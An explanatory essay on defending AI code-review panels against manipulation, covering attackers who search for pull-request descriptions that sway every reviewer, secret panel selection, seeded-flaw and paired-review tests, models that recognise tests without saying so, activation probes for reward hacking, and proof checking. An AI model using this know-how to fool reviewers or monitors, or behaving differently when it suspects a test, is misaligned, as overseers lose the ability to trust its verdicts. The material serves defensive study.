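If a false approval and a false rejection are equally bad, a reviewer should reject a patch when its estimated risk is above 50%. If a false approval is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. This weighting should change the threshold but not the estimate of risk, since the code is the same. But when Kudum and colleagues put the tenfold weighting and its threshold in the prompt, the reviewers' estimates changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the change was clearly larger than that. With that prompt, all four scored worse under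 the tenfold weighting than they would have by rejecting every patch.

The researchers got better results by asking only for the risk and applying the threshold in ordinary code. But at a cost ratio of ten to one, this method rejected every patch too, even when it combined a reviewer's score with one from a separate model. The estimates were not reliable enough to bring the risk of any patch below 9%. Half the patches in this test were bad, so the same reviewers might approve some changes in a real project, where bad ones are rarer. The models tested also have newer successors. Still, an organisation that sets a strict threshold should check whether its panel approves anything.

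### Errors that somebody chose

Nobody in these experiments tried to mislead the reviewers, so all the misses were ordinary mistakes. But someone who wants a malicious change approved can look for material that misleads every reviewer on the panel.

Suppose an attacker could write 1,000 different descriptions of a malicious change to the fines code. Fifty would sway one of the library's reviewers, 50 would sway the other, and five would sway both. The correlation across these descriptions is only about 0.05, and one picked at random would have a 0.5% chance of getting past both reviewers. But the attacker needs only one of the five, and can find it by practising on both models. The attacker's success therefore depends on whether a description that sways both reviewers exists and how hard it is to find, while the correlation only describes how the reviewers do on average.

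Such descriptions are plausible because models share weaknesses as well as blind spots. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that some manipulations of AI agents in a public competition worked on models from several families.

Induced errors may not always overlap more than honest ones. Two reviewers may both miss the leap-year fault because neither opened the calendar module, yet respond very differently to a false description. The strongest agents that Melo and colleagues tested resisted most of the descriptions that misled weaker ones, so a panel with one such agent might stop many attacks. The review studies don't settle whether induced errors overlap more, because none of them included code from a dishonest author. An organisation that has measured φ on ordinary bugs knows how much a second model helps against those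 bugs, but it should not use the same figure for attacks. That figure is more likely to underestimate the overlap than to overestimate it, because an attacker can keep searching for cases in which the reviewers fail together.

The decision rule also determines how many reviewers an attacker has to sway. With three reviewers, the attacker must sway all three if any one objection blocks a change, two if the majority decides, and only one if all three must object to block it. Under the last rule, each added reviewer gives the attacker another chance.

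### Keeping the panel secret

The defender can respond by keeping the list of models private or, as with diverse double-compiling, by choosing the models after the author has submitted the final version.

How much extra reviewers help depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose the library draws three reviewers at random from a pool of five, and the attacker's description would sway three of the five. If any objection blocks a change, the attacker succeeds only when all three swayed reviewers are drawn, which happens in one of the ten possible panels, or 10% of the time. If a majority must object, the attacker needs at least two swayed reviewers on the panel, and the chance is 70%. If all three must object, the attacker always succeeds, because every possible panel includes at least one swayed reviewer. These figures assume that every reviewer that isn't swayed will object,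 which is optimistic, since some may miss the flaw anyway.

Secrecy helps much less if the attacker can find a description that works on every model in the pool. A model the attacker never practised on may have the same weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues tested two models that had not taken part in the competition, using manipulations that had succeeded in it. The manipulations worked 16% of the time on one model and 35% on the other. These figures are only a rough guide, because both models were closely related to ones in the competition and the test measured harmful actions by agents, not verdicts on code. They suggest that choosing the model late would stop many prepared attacks but not all.

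An attacker can also keep resubmitting a change. If the library draws a new panel each time, a 10% chance of drawing a favourable panel becomes a 65% chance over ten tries. The library can stop this from working by keeping every objection open until a person has dealt with it, even if a later panel approves the change.

A large pool can also lead to more missed flaws when nobody is trying to subvert the reviewers. To have five models to draw from, the library may need to include some that are much worse at review than its best one, and a random draw will sometimes produce a panel made up mostly of weaker models. Results from Xiang and colleagues and from Kudum and colleagues suggest that a weak second reviewer adds little and can do harm if it can change code. The library could avoid the worst panels by using its strongest reviewer on every change, drawing only the others at random, and letting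 any reviewer's objection block the change. An attacker could then prepare for the strongest reviewer, but would still have to sway the others without knowing which models they were.

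## Testing a reviewer for signs of manipulation

The library can test any reviewer it chooses by controlling what the reviewer reads. It can plant known flaws in code, change the text around a program, or compare a reviewer that has handled suspect code with one that hasn't. It can also use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed.

### Planting known flaws

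A seeded defect is a known fault that a tester plants in code to see whether a reviewer notices it. Mills proposed the idea at IBM in 1972 to estimate how many faults software testing had missed, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997).

The library could plant one flaw in each of 300 changes and mix these changes with sound ones, so that it can count false alarms too. It should count a flaw as found only if a comment identifies it. It should run the test on a copy of the project, so that a planted flaw can't reach the program borrowers depend on.

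Suppose the reviewer finds all 300. If it misses each flaw with probability p, the chance of no misses in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The library can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a reviewer with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. One miss would raise this limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%. With no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 planted flaws. The flaws also have to differ enough to count as separate trials, because the library would learn little more from ten near-copies of the leap-year bug than from one.

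The limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones, which may be unusually easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's objection that seeded defects are much easier to find than natural ones. Suppose the reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted flaws and 20 real ones. Under Mills's method, the library would assume that the reviewer finds 80% of real flaws too, which implies 25 in total and five still hidden. If the reviewer actually finds only half of the real flaws, there are 40 in total and 20 are still hidden.

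A perfect score should therefore make the library suspicious of its test. The best model that Yang and colleagues tested found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities in real projects, so a reviewer that finds 300 out of 300 was probably given an easy set. The library could make the test more realistic by putting back bugs that its programmers made and later fixed. But if the project is public, the fixes may be in the model's training data.

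A reviewer that misses 1% of flaws may be overlooking them at random, or it may always miss one particular kind, which an attacker could exploit every time. The organisation should therefore check what the missed flaws have in common as well as how many there are. It is also a warning sign if the reviewer starts to miss flaws that it used to find.

Planting flaws in honestly described changes measures only how often the reviewer misses flaws when nothing is trying to mislead it. Adding misleading descriptions makes the test more relevant to subversion, though a fixed set can't show how the reviewer would handle an attacker who adapts. The test also can't reveal a corrupted model whose faults appear only in circumstances the test leaves out.

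### The same program with different text around it

To test for subversion directly, the library can have the same program reviewed with and without content that doesn't affect its behaviour. It might submit each of 200 past changes twice, once with the original comments and description and once with short, neutral ones. Neutral text is better than none, because a change without a description could look odd to the reviewer. If its build is reproducible, the library can compile both versions and check that the executables are identical, although it may first have to stop the compiler from recording line numbers.

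Suppose the verdict changes for 15 of the 200 pairs. In 12 of these, the reviewer approves the change only with the original text, and in three it approves only with the neutral text. McNemar's test, which Thornton also used, treats these 15 changes like tosses of a fair coin. If the text had no effect, the chance of 12 or more towards approval would be

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 ≈ 0.0176

The numbers in brackets count the ways to choose 12, 13, 14 or 15 pairs out of 15, and 32,768 is 2^15. Doubling the result to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.035. A library that ran this test on new changes every month could expect a split at least this uneven about once every 28 months even if the text never had any effect.

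Even a low p-value would not prove manipulation, because comments can carry true information. For example, the fines code may appear to charge borrowers for days when the library is closed, until a comment explains that the calendar module has already removed those days. A reviewer that checks the module and then approves the change has used the comment properly. Somebody therefore has to read the text behind each of the 12 approvals and check its claims. If the claims are true and relevant, the text improved the review. If a comment says that a security team approved the code and no such team exists, the library should investigate whoever wrote the comment.

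Planting a known flaw in the change makes the result easier to interpret. If the reviewer rejects the flawed change with neutral text but approves it with the original text, the approval is wrong regardless of what the text contains.

A test should compare the reviewer's results on the same programs with and without misleading comments. Thornton tried the three most elaborate kinds of misleading comment on only the first 30 of his 100 programs, and the flaws in those 30 happened to be easier to find. As a result, the comments appeared to improve detection when he compared the results with those for the full set. Most of the apparent improvement disappeared when he compared the same 30 programs with and without the comments.

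The library can also use paired reviews to investigate one suspicious approval, running the review ten times with the author's description and ten times with a neutral one, with a new random seed each time. If the reviewer approves the change nine times with the author's description and twice with the neutral one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.005. This method can expose a description that reliably sways the reviewer, whereas exact re-runs of the original review would only confirm the approval.

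Paired reviews can't reveal a flaw that the reviewer misses in both versions, because the verdict doesn't change. They also can't reveal the influence of anything that stays the same in both, such as variable names, the project's instruction file or a stored memory. If all 200 changes came from honest authors, the result shows how ordinary text affects the reviewer but is weak evidence of how text written to mislead it would.

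### Comparing a reviewer with a clean copy

Something a reviewer read last month may still affect it through its memory or the project's instructions. To detect this, the library needs a clean copy of the reviewer that uses the same model but has the memory and instruction file from before the suspect code arrived. The library then gives the current reviewer and the clean copy the same fixed set of cases.

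Suppose the set contains 400 planted flaws. The clean copy misses 30 and the exposed copy misses 45. The clean copy finds 20 flaws that the exposed copy misses, and the exposed copy finds five that the clean copy misses. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004, so the two copies probably differ.

The suspect code may not be the cause, since ordinary memories also influence reviews. Testing a third copy that has handled a similar number of trusted changes would help settle this. If it also misses about 45 flaws, memory makes the reviewer worse in general. The library should run all the copies at about the same time, because the vendor could update the model between tests. It should also stop them from storing new memories during the test, or the early cases could affect the later ones.

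The library should compare the reviewer's behaviour as well as its verdicts. A reviewer that now writes its comments in French, or no longer opens the calendar module, has changed even if it finds just as many flaws. If the library can repeat reviews exactly, it can rule out chance as the cause of any individual difference.

Lasting changes may affect very few cases. A false memory about how the calendar module handles dates won't affect 400 cases that have nothing to do with dates, so the set should include plenty of cases involving the parts of the project that the suspect code touched. A person should also read whatever the reviewer has added to its memory and instructions since the clean copy was made. This takes less work than 400 reviews and can show the library which cases to include.

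The comparison has the same weakness as recompiling a suspect compiler with itself. If the corruption came from the model's training, or from a memory saved before the clean copy was made, both copies will have it and their results will match.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Biologists who want to know how many deer live in a forest can catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If a quarter of the second group have marks, the marked deer probably make up about a quarter of the population. This method is called capture–recapture. In code review, the flaws that one reviewer finds are the marked deer, and those that a second reviewer finds are the second group. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

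N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Unlike a test with planted flaws, this method seems to estimate how many real flaws remain without anyone knowing the right answers in advance. A high estimate compared with the number of flaws found would suggest that the code needs another review.

The estimate can be far too low, as the counts from Song's comparison of one and two models show. Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found, so the formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The two models found 85 different errors between them, so the library would have expected about 17 more, but 65 remained.

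El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the same formula in a way that explains the error. Let a be the number of flaws that both reviewers found, b and c the numbers that only one of them found, and d the unknown number that neither found. The odds ratio is

α = (a × d) / (b × c)

If the reviewers' findings are independent, α is 1, so d equals b × c / a. For Song's reviewers, this gives 21 × 29 / 35, or 17.4. The true value of d was 65, which makes α about 3.7. The two models tended to find the same errors, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many errors remain, so correlated reviewers make code look cleaner than it is.

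*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, recommends the method assuming that reviewers are independent, and suggests that two or three structured passes catch nearly all defects. In Song's experiment, even three different models together missed 63 of the 150 errors.

### What inspections by people showed

Software engineers discovered this problem with human reviewers in the 1990s. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs were the first to use capture–recapture to estimate the number of defects in inspections, where several people independently search a document for defects. Nobody knew the true number, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors generally said yes. This was weak evidence, because inspectors who had all missed a defect would not have counted it when judging the estimate.

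Briand and colleagues had better data. NASA professionals had inspected several requirements documents, and the researchers had lists of defects that people had made while writing the documents or discovered later in development. They tried every possible team of each size and compared the estimated number of defects with the true number. The estimates were usually too low, and no method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors.

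With four or five inspectors, the best method was a jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being easier to find than others. Its typical error was between 5% and 16%. Its simplest form takes the number of different flaws found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k reviewers found. For Song's two reviewers, that gives 85 + 50/2, or 110, which is still much too low.

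Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections. Briand and colleagues had hoped that such corrections would help, but their later study, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), found theoretical limits to adjusting estimates by their past errors, and the data confirmed those limits. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most software research had evaluated the estimators and that the field still needed experience using them.

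El Emam and Laitenberger give the best case for using the method with only two reviewers. They point out that an organisation needs to decide whether to inspect a document again, and a rough estimate may be enough for that. In their simulations, a version of the formula by Chapman led to better decisions than never inspecting anything twice:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For Song's reviewers, Chapman's version also gives an estimated total of about 102 errors, so they appear to have found 83% of them, although they really found only 57%. If the library repeats any review that appears to have found less than 90% of the errors, it will correctly repeat this one, but with a threshold of 80% it will stop.

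False alarms push the estimate up because they rarely appear on both reviewers' lists, so they increase n₁ or n₂ without increasing m. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this on a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They ran a simple text search for places where one file used something from another, then compared the matches with a complete list of 88,003 such uses. Only 81.8% of the matches were correct, and the capture–recapture estimate was 1.22 times too high. When one list is complete and accurate, the estimate is too high by a factor of exactly 1 divided by the share of correct entries on the other list, however many uses it misses.

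AI reviewers raise many false alarms. On average, fewer than a third of the comments from Song's two reviewers matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have described real defects that nobody had planted. If the library counted 20 of Claude's false alarms as real errors, the estimate would rise from 102 to 139, which is closer to the truth only because two mistakes partly cancel out. The library should therefore verify each finding before counting it.

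The library could also measure α with planted flaws and use it to correct the estimate. If α had been 3 in earlier tests, the library would multiply 17.4 by 3 and expect about 52 undiscovered errors. That estimate is much better than 17, but the correction works only if planted flaws are similar to real ones.

Capture–recapture is especially poor at detecting subversion. If a misleading description had hidden ten of the 35 errors that both of Song's reviewers found, the reviewers would have found 46 and 54 errors, with 25 in common, and the estimated total would have fallen from 102 to 99. The code would have looked slightly cleaner even though it contained the same 150 errors.

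### Whether a reviewer can recognise a test

All these tests assume that a reviewer behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary work. A model could behave differently without intending to cheat. If a change looks like an exercise, the model may search it for a hidden mistake, just as a person would read more carefully in an exam. The measured miss rate would then be lower than in ordinary work.

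Models sometimes recognise tests without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found when Claude Opus 4.6 was examined before its release, where the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation to be a test but its output did not mention one. These were tests of the model's general behaviour, and none of the sources here measures how often AI code reviewers recognise planted flaws.

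Models may also learn about tests during training. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that models trained on descriptions of how evaluations work score as safer on them. If an organisation publishes its test cases or describes them in detail, later models may do better on the test without getting better at reviewing ordinary code.

The same digest reports that researchers measure misbehaviour more accurately when they replay real conversations. For code review, the library could plant a flaw in a real past pull request and keep its original discussion, writing style and untidy details. It could also submit each case twice and tell the reviewer in only one submission that it is a test. If the reviewer finds many more flaws when told, its ordinary test scores may also be too high. If the results are the same, the reviewer may be equally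 careful in both, or it may have recognised the test without being told.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations, which influence what it writes. Researchers can read these numbers to look for things that the model's comments don't reveal. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI code reviewer's written reasons for an approval may therefore become a poorer guide to what caused it.

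One way to read activations is to translate them into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have preserved much of the information. Suppose a reviewer writes that the fines code handles leap years correctly, but the description of the reviewer's activations refers mostly to the author's assurance that someone tested this. The library would then have good reason to check the code itself.

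Such a description is only a lead, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or understandable explanations. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

Probes are simpler and need less computation, since each one detects a single pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, meaning they get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Its probes can detect this signal while the model is working. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, agents that investigate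 further and, finally, people.

The later layers are necessary to sort through a probe's warnings, most of which may be false. Suppose that five of 10,000 reviews are subverted, and that the probe detects 90% of these but also flags 1% of normal reviews. It will flag about 100 normal reviews and four or five subverted ones, so more than 95% of its warnings will be false.

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. In activation steering, they add numbers to the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept while the model runs. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that simple steering was more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work on models that recognise tests. A vendor could weaken the concept of being tested and measure whether its reviewer still finds as many planted flaws. If it finds fewer, awareness of the test may have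 inflated the original score, but the steering could also have made the model worse at reviewing in general.

A customer of a closed model can't do any of this, because only the vendor can see the activations. An organisation that runs an open model can, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained translators for several popular open models. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers poorly understand their limits, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

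Internal monitoring may also be better at detecting dishonesty than at detecting mistaken trust. A model that cheats may represent the cheating internally, where a probe could find it. But a reviewer that accepts a false description of the fines code may represent its approval as correct, just as it would after an honest and careful review. A probe might learn to recognise approvals that depend more on the author's claims than on the code, but none of these studies tested this for code review.

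## Verdicts that can be checked without trusting the reviewer

A programmer can confirm a reported bug by running the code, no matter who reported it. An approval is harder to check because it claims that the code has no bugs for any input the program could receive. Nobody can run the program on every input, so the library normally has to take each approval on trust.

Some approvals can come with evidence that anyone can check. If someone supplies a proof that the code has a particular property, a small program can check the proof, regardless of who wrote it or whether they had been misled.

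### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with its answer, and a separate checker uses the witness to confirm that the answer is right. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) introduces the idea with a problem about dividing things into two groups.

Suppose the library has two rooms and a list of pairs of reading groups that can't share a room. An ordinary program reports only whether a workable arrangement exists. If one does, a certifying program also returns each group's room, and the checker confirms that no listed pair shares a room. If none exists, the program returns a ring with an odd number of groups, in which each group clashes with the next. The rooms would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The checker can therefore confirm that no arrangement works without trying them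 all.

The library doesn't need to know how the program found the ring, or why such a ring always exists when the answer is no. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also showed that any program can be made to produce a weaker kind of witness with little loss of speed, but only if someone already has a formal proof that it is correct.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies a similar idea to programs from untrusted sources. The organisation that will run the program publishes a safety policy, and the program's author sends a proof that the program complies. The organisation's software works out from the program what must be true for it to comply, then checks that the proof establishes exactly that. If an attacker alters the program or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the program still complies with the policy. Necula contrasts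 this with digital signatures, which require trusting a signer who could be careless or malicious.

In code review, the policy would come from the library, and the author of the pull request would supply the proof, probably with a model's help. A misleading description could affect the model's output but not the checker's result, because the description isn't part of the checker's input.

### A proof that an index stays in range

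An array is a numbered list of values. In languages such as C, a program that reads past the end of an array may crash or return unrelated data. Suppose the fines code stores n daily charges in an array, numbered from 0 to n − 1, and adds them up in a loop. The loop starts with i = 0 and, while i < n, adds charge number i to the total and increases i by 1.

The safety policy requires 0 ≤ i < n whenever the program reads a charge. Tests with three charges and with ten would leave every other length untested. A proof can cover them all with a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true every time the program returns to the start of the loop. Here the invariant is i ≥ 0, and the checker has to confirm three conditions:

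1. The invariant is true at the start: 0 ≥ 0.
2. It makes every read safe: if i ≥ 0 and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n.
3. It stays true after each step: if i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0.

These conditions cover arrays of any length. Suppose the author writes i ≤ n instead of i < n, by mistake or on purpose. The second condition becomes "if i ≥ 0 and i ≤ n, then 0 ≤ i < n", which is false when i equals n. No valid proof exists, so a sound checker will reject any proof the author submits. Adding a comment that a security team has checked the loop has no effect, because the conditions don't depend on comments.

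ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a working decompressor for the Zstandard file format. It is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. At one point, the program reads the first byte of a block, which would be an error if the block were empty. A short proof in the code establishes that a block of this type always contains exactly one byte, so the program can safely read it without checking the length at run time.

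### Running the specification

A proof that an index stays in range doesn't show that the fine is correct. To check the fine, the library has to write down what a correct fine is. An executable specification does this in a form that a computer can run, often as a set of examples. One example might say that if the charge is 20p a day and a book due on 28 February 2028 is returned on 1 March, the fine is 40p. A program that charges twice for the leap day would return 60p and fail.

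In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review without such a specification is circular. The reviewer has only the code, so it checks the code against itself rather than against what people wanted. If similar training gave the writing and reviewing models the same misconception, the reviewer will find nothing wrong. A model from another company may not share the misconception, but it still has no record of what the code was meant to do.

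Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. The first used textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. Claude found every bug in all five runs, which went against the hypothesis. The second used bugs that broke the conventions of fields such as insurance or finance. Claude found three of them every time and a fourth in four runs out of five. It never found the fifth, a wrong method for estimating interest rates between known points. In all five runs, it raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

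The third experiment gave four reviewers another five functions that broke specialist rules. The table shows the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When a "gas day" begins | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical code can be the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
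| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All four reviewers missed the diagnosis bug in all 20 runs. Under medical coding rules, a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis, but there is no sign of this rule in the function. The fuel bug swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it and stated in every run that the swapped figures were the official ones.

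The executable specifications caught all 15 bugs, but Zietsman admits this comparison was unfair. Whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were and aimed at them. A library writing tests for its fines code wouldn't know which mistakes to expect, so the perfect score doesn't show how many bugs ordinary tests would catch. The reviewers also never saw the rules in the tests. In the first attempt at the second experiment, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the correct rules, and Zietsman removed them because the reviewer could compare the code with the description. The experiments therefore support writing the rules down, but they don't show how much better it is to run the rules as tests than to give them to the reviewer. Zietsman calls for a controlled study that includes reviewers with a specification.

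Tests have two weaknesses against a dishonest author. If a pull request can change the tests, the author can replace 40p with 60p in them. The library should therefore control the specification, as the organisation controls the policy in proof-carrying code, and require separate approval for any edit to it. The author can also write code that gives the right answer only for the dates in the tests. Keeping some tests private would make this harder, and a proof that covers every date would prevent it.

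### Who checks the specification and the checker

Even with a valid proof, the library has to trust the statement that the proof establishes, the program that checks the proof, and whatever built and runs that program.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows how the statement can fall short. Ten AI agents had written a version of the zlib compression software in Lean and proved that it works. One of the main theorems states that if the program compresses any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompresses the result, it recovers the original data. A program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so somebody has to check that the theorems together describe what users want.

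The post's author removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know about the verification, and told the agent to attack the program. The agent ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a 156-byte file that could crash the part that reads archives, which nobody had verified. It also found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The runtime added 24 to the requested size of an array, and for enormous sizes the total exceeded the largest number the computer could store and wrapped around to a small one. The proof about the fines loop similarly assumes that i can always increase by 1.

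The usual way to make a proof checker trustworthy is to keep it small. People and models can use complicated tools to find a proof, but a short program called the kernel checks every step by fixed rules. A bug in the tools may prevent someone from finding a proof, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept an invalid one. The trusted part of the system in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* is less than 2,700 lines long, including the safety rules. The checker uses no outside libraries and is small enough for people to examine its machine instructions directly, so they depend less on the compiler.

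Small kernels can still have bugs. On 25 July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Both Lean's official kernel and a separately written checker called nanoda accepted it, according to a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). Three days later, a programmer traced the false result to a bug in the official kernel, and Lean's developers released a fix the same day. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, the bug allowed a malicious file to get any theorem accepted.

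Nanoda didn't have the Lean kernel's bug, but an older version had an unrelated one, and the false proof exploited both. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. A library that checked proofs with both Lean and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the false proof.

Errors outside the kernel matter too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts up text. The company discovered the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A library that accepts proofs from strangers should therefore export each finished proof and check it with separate programs, rather than rely on the tick in its programming software.

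### Checking the compiler's work

The checker also needs a compiler, and a corrupted compiler could make it accept anything. Diverse double-compiling can help, since a small checker is easier to rebuild with a second compiler. Some projects avoid the usual compiler. One is SampCert, a verified privacy tool used by Amazon Web Services, which Lean's developers describe in a June 2026 presentation. A custom program converts SampCert's Lean code into the version that runs, so its users have to trust that program instead of Lean's compiler.

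De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, propose a way to check each compilation separately. They calculate one number from the source code and another from the compiled program, and the two should match. To turn a + b into a number, for example, they assign 4 to a, 3 to + and 7 to b, then use these as powers of the first three prime numbers:

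2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the original symbols and their order from the result. For a full program, the method uses one set of rules for the source code and another for the machine instructions. These rules give a return statement the same power as the pair of instructions that carries it out. A backdoor inserted by the compiler would add instructions to the compiled program, so the numbers would differ.

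This seems to avoid the need for a second compiler, but the library would still have to trust the program that calculates the numbers. The prototype handles only a small part of the C language and a compiler that makes no optimisations. It was tested on 20 programs, the largest with 145 syntactic parts. Its designers have not yet studied how well it resists forgery. A match also doesn't establish that the source code is safe or correct.

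### Why a second checker helps more than a second reviewer

Two AI reviewers can disagree about a change without either being faulty. But if two proof checkers disagree about whether a proof follows the rules, at least one of them has a bug, except in a few borderline cases where the rules allow either verdict. Its developers can find and fix the bug, then add the proof to a shared set of tests so that other checkers don't repeat the mistake.

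Lean Kernel Arena maintains such a set. In November 2026 it listed 36 checkers and variants, written in languages as different as Rust, Haskell and COBOL. It tested them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Eleven, including the official checker, got all 247 right. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The tests cover known cases, so a perfect score doesn't rule out undiscovered bugs.

An organisation can require several good proof checkers to all accept a proof without blocking much sound work, because good checkers, unlike a panel of AI reviewers, agree on valid proofs. Running extra checkers also takes little computing time. The official checker needs about 34 minutes of it to check Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest needs about one.

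Checkers with shared origins can still fail together. According to Lean Kernel Arena, the checker lean4lean is a direct adaptation of the official kernel and "not really an independent implementation". However, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports proofs that parts of the kernel are correct, and this work exposed a bug that could have let false theorems through.

The Collatz case shows that an attacker can get one invalid proof past two checkers, just as one misleading description can get past two reviewers. But the proof relies on a specific bug in each checker, so it stops working once developers fix either bug. Nobody has a comparable way to fix a language model so that a misleading description and every rewording of it stop working.

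### What proofs cost in 2026

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. ImperialViolet cites the example of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. Its team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code.

AI has made proving properties of code much cheaper. For the Zstandard decompressor, several models could prove a demanding theorem about a decoding table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The theorem covers the table's size, the number of entries for each symbol and where each entry can lead. The models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proof easier, and the finished decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one. ImperialViolet warns that the effort may grow quickly in larger systems.

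*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a larger project, the verification of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The project took 102 days and 2,153 hours of work by AI agents. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several cloud computers cost extra. These costs exclude the researchers' own time, which may have cost more, since the agents received 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day.

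Everyday fixes take less computation to verify, but the proof still adds to the total. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fixed reported problems in real software. With one verification tool, each attempt used about 200,000 input tokens in an ordinary setting and 438,000 when the agent had to complete the whole verified task. Token use depended mainly on how much formal work the task required.

A cheaper option is model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a simplified description of the software. *Specula* (2026) used AI to write and check these descriptions for 48 real systems. The median cost was $57 and the median time was 3.7 hours. Model checking is useful for finding bugs, but if it finds none in the description, the code itself may still have some.

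AI still produces a lot of code without proofs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) notes that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying it at the time. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) points out that AI has reduced the effort needed to produce proofs but not, by itself, the effort needed to trust them. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it covers the properties that matter.

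### Properties that nobody has specified

A program can satisfy every theorem about it and still do harm. The fines code could keep every index in range, calculate every fine correctly and also send borrowers' addresses to a stranger. De Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira make a similar point about proof-carrying code, which can rule out bad memory accesses but doesn't address hidden malicious behaviour that the safety policy permits.

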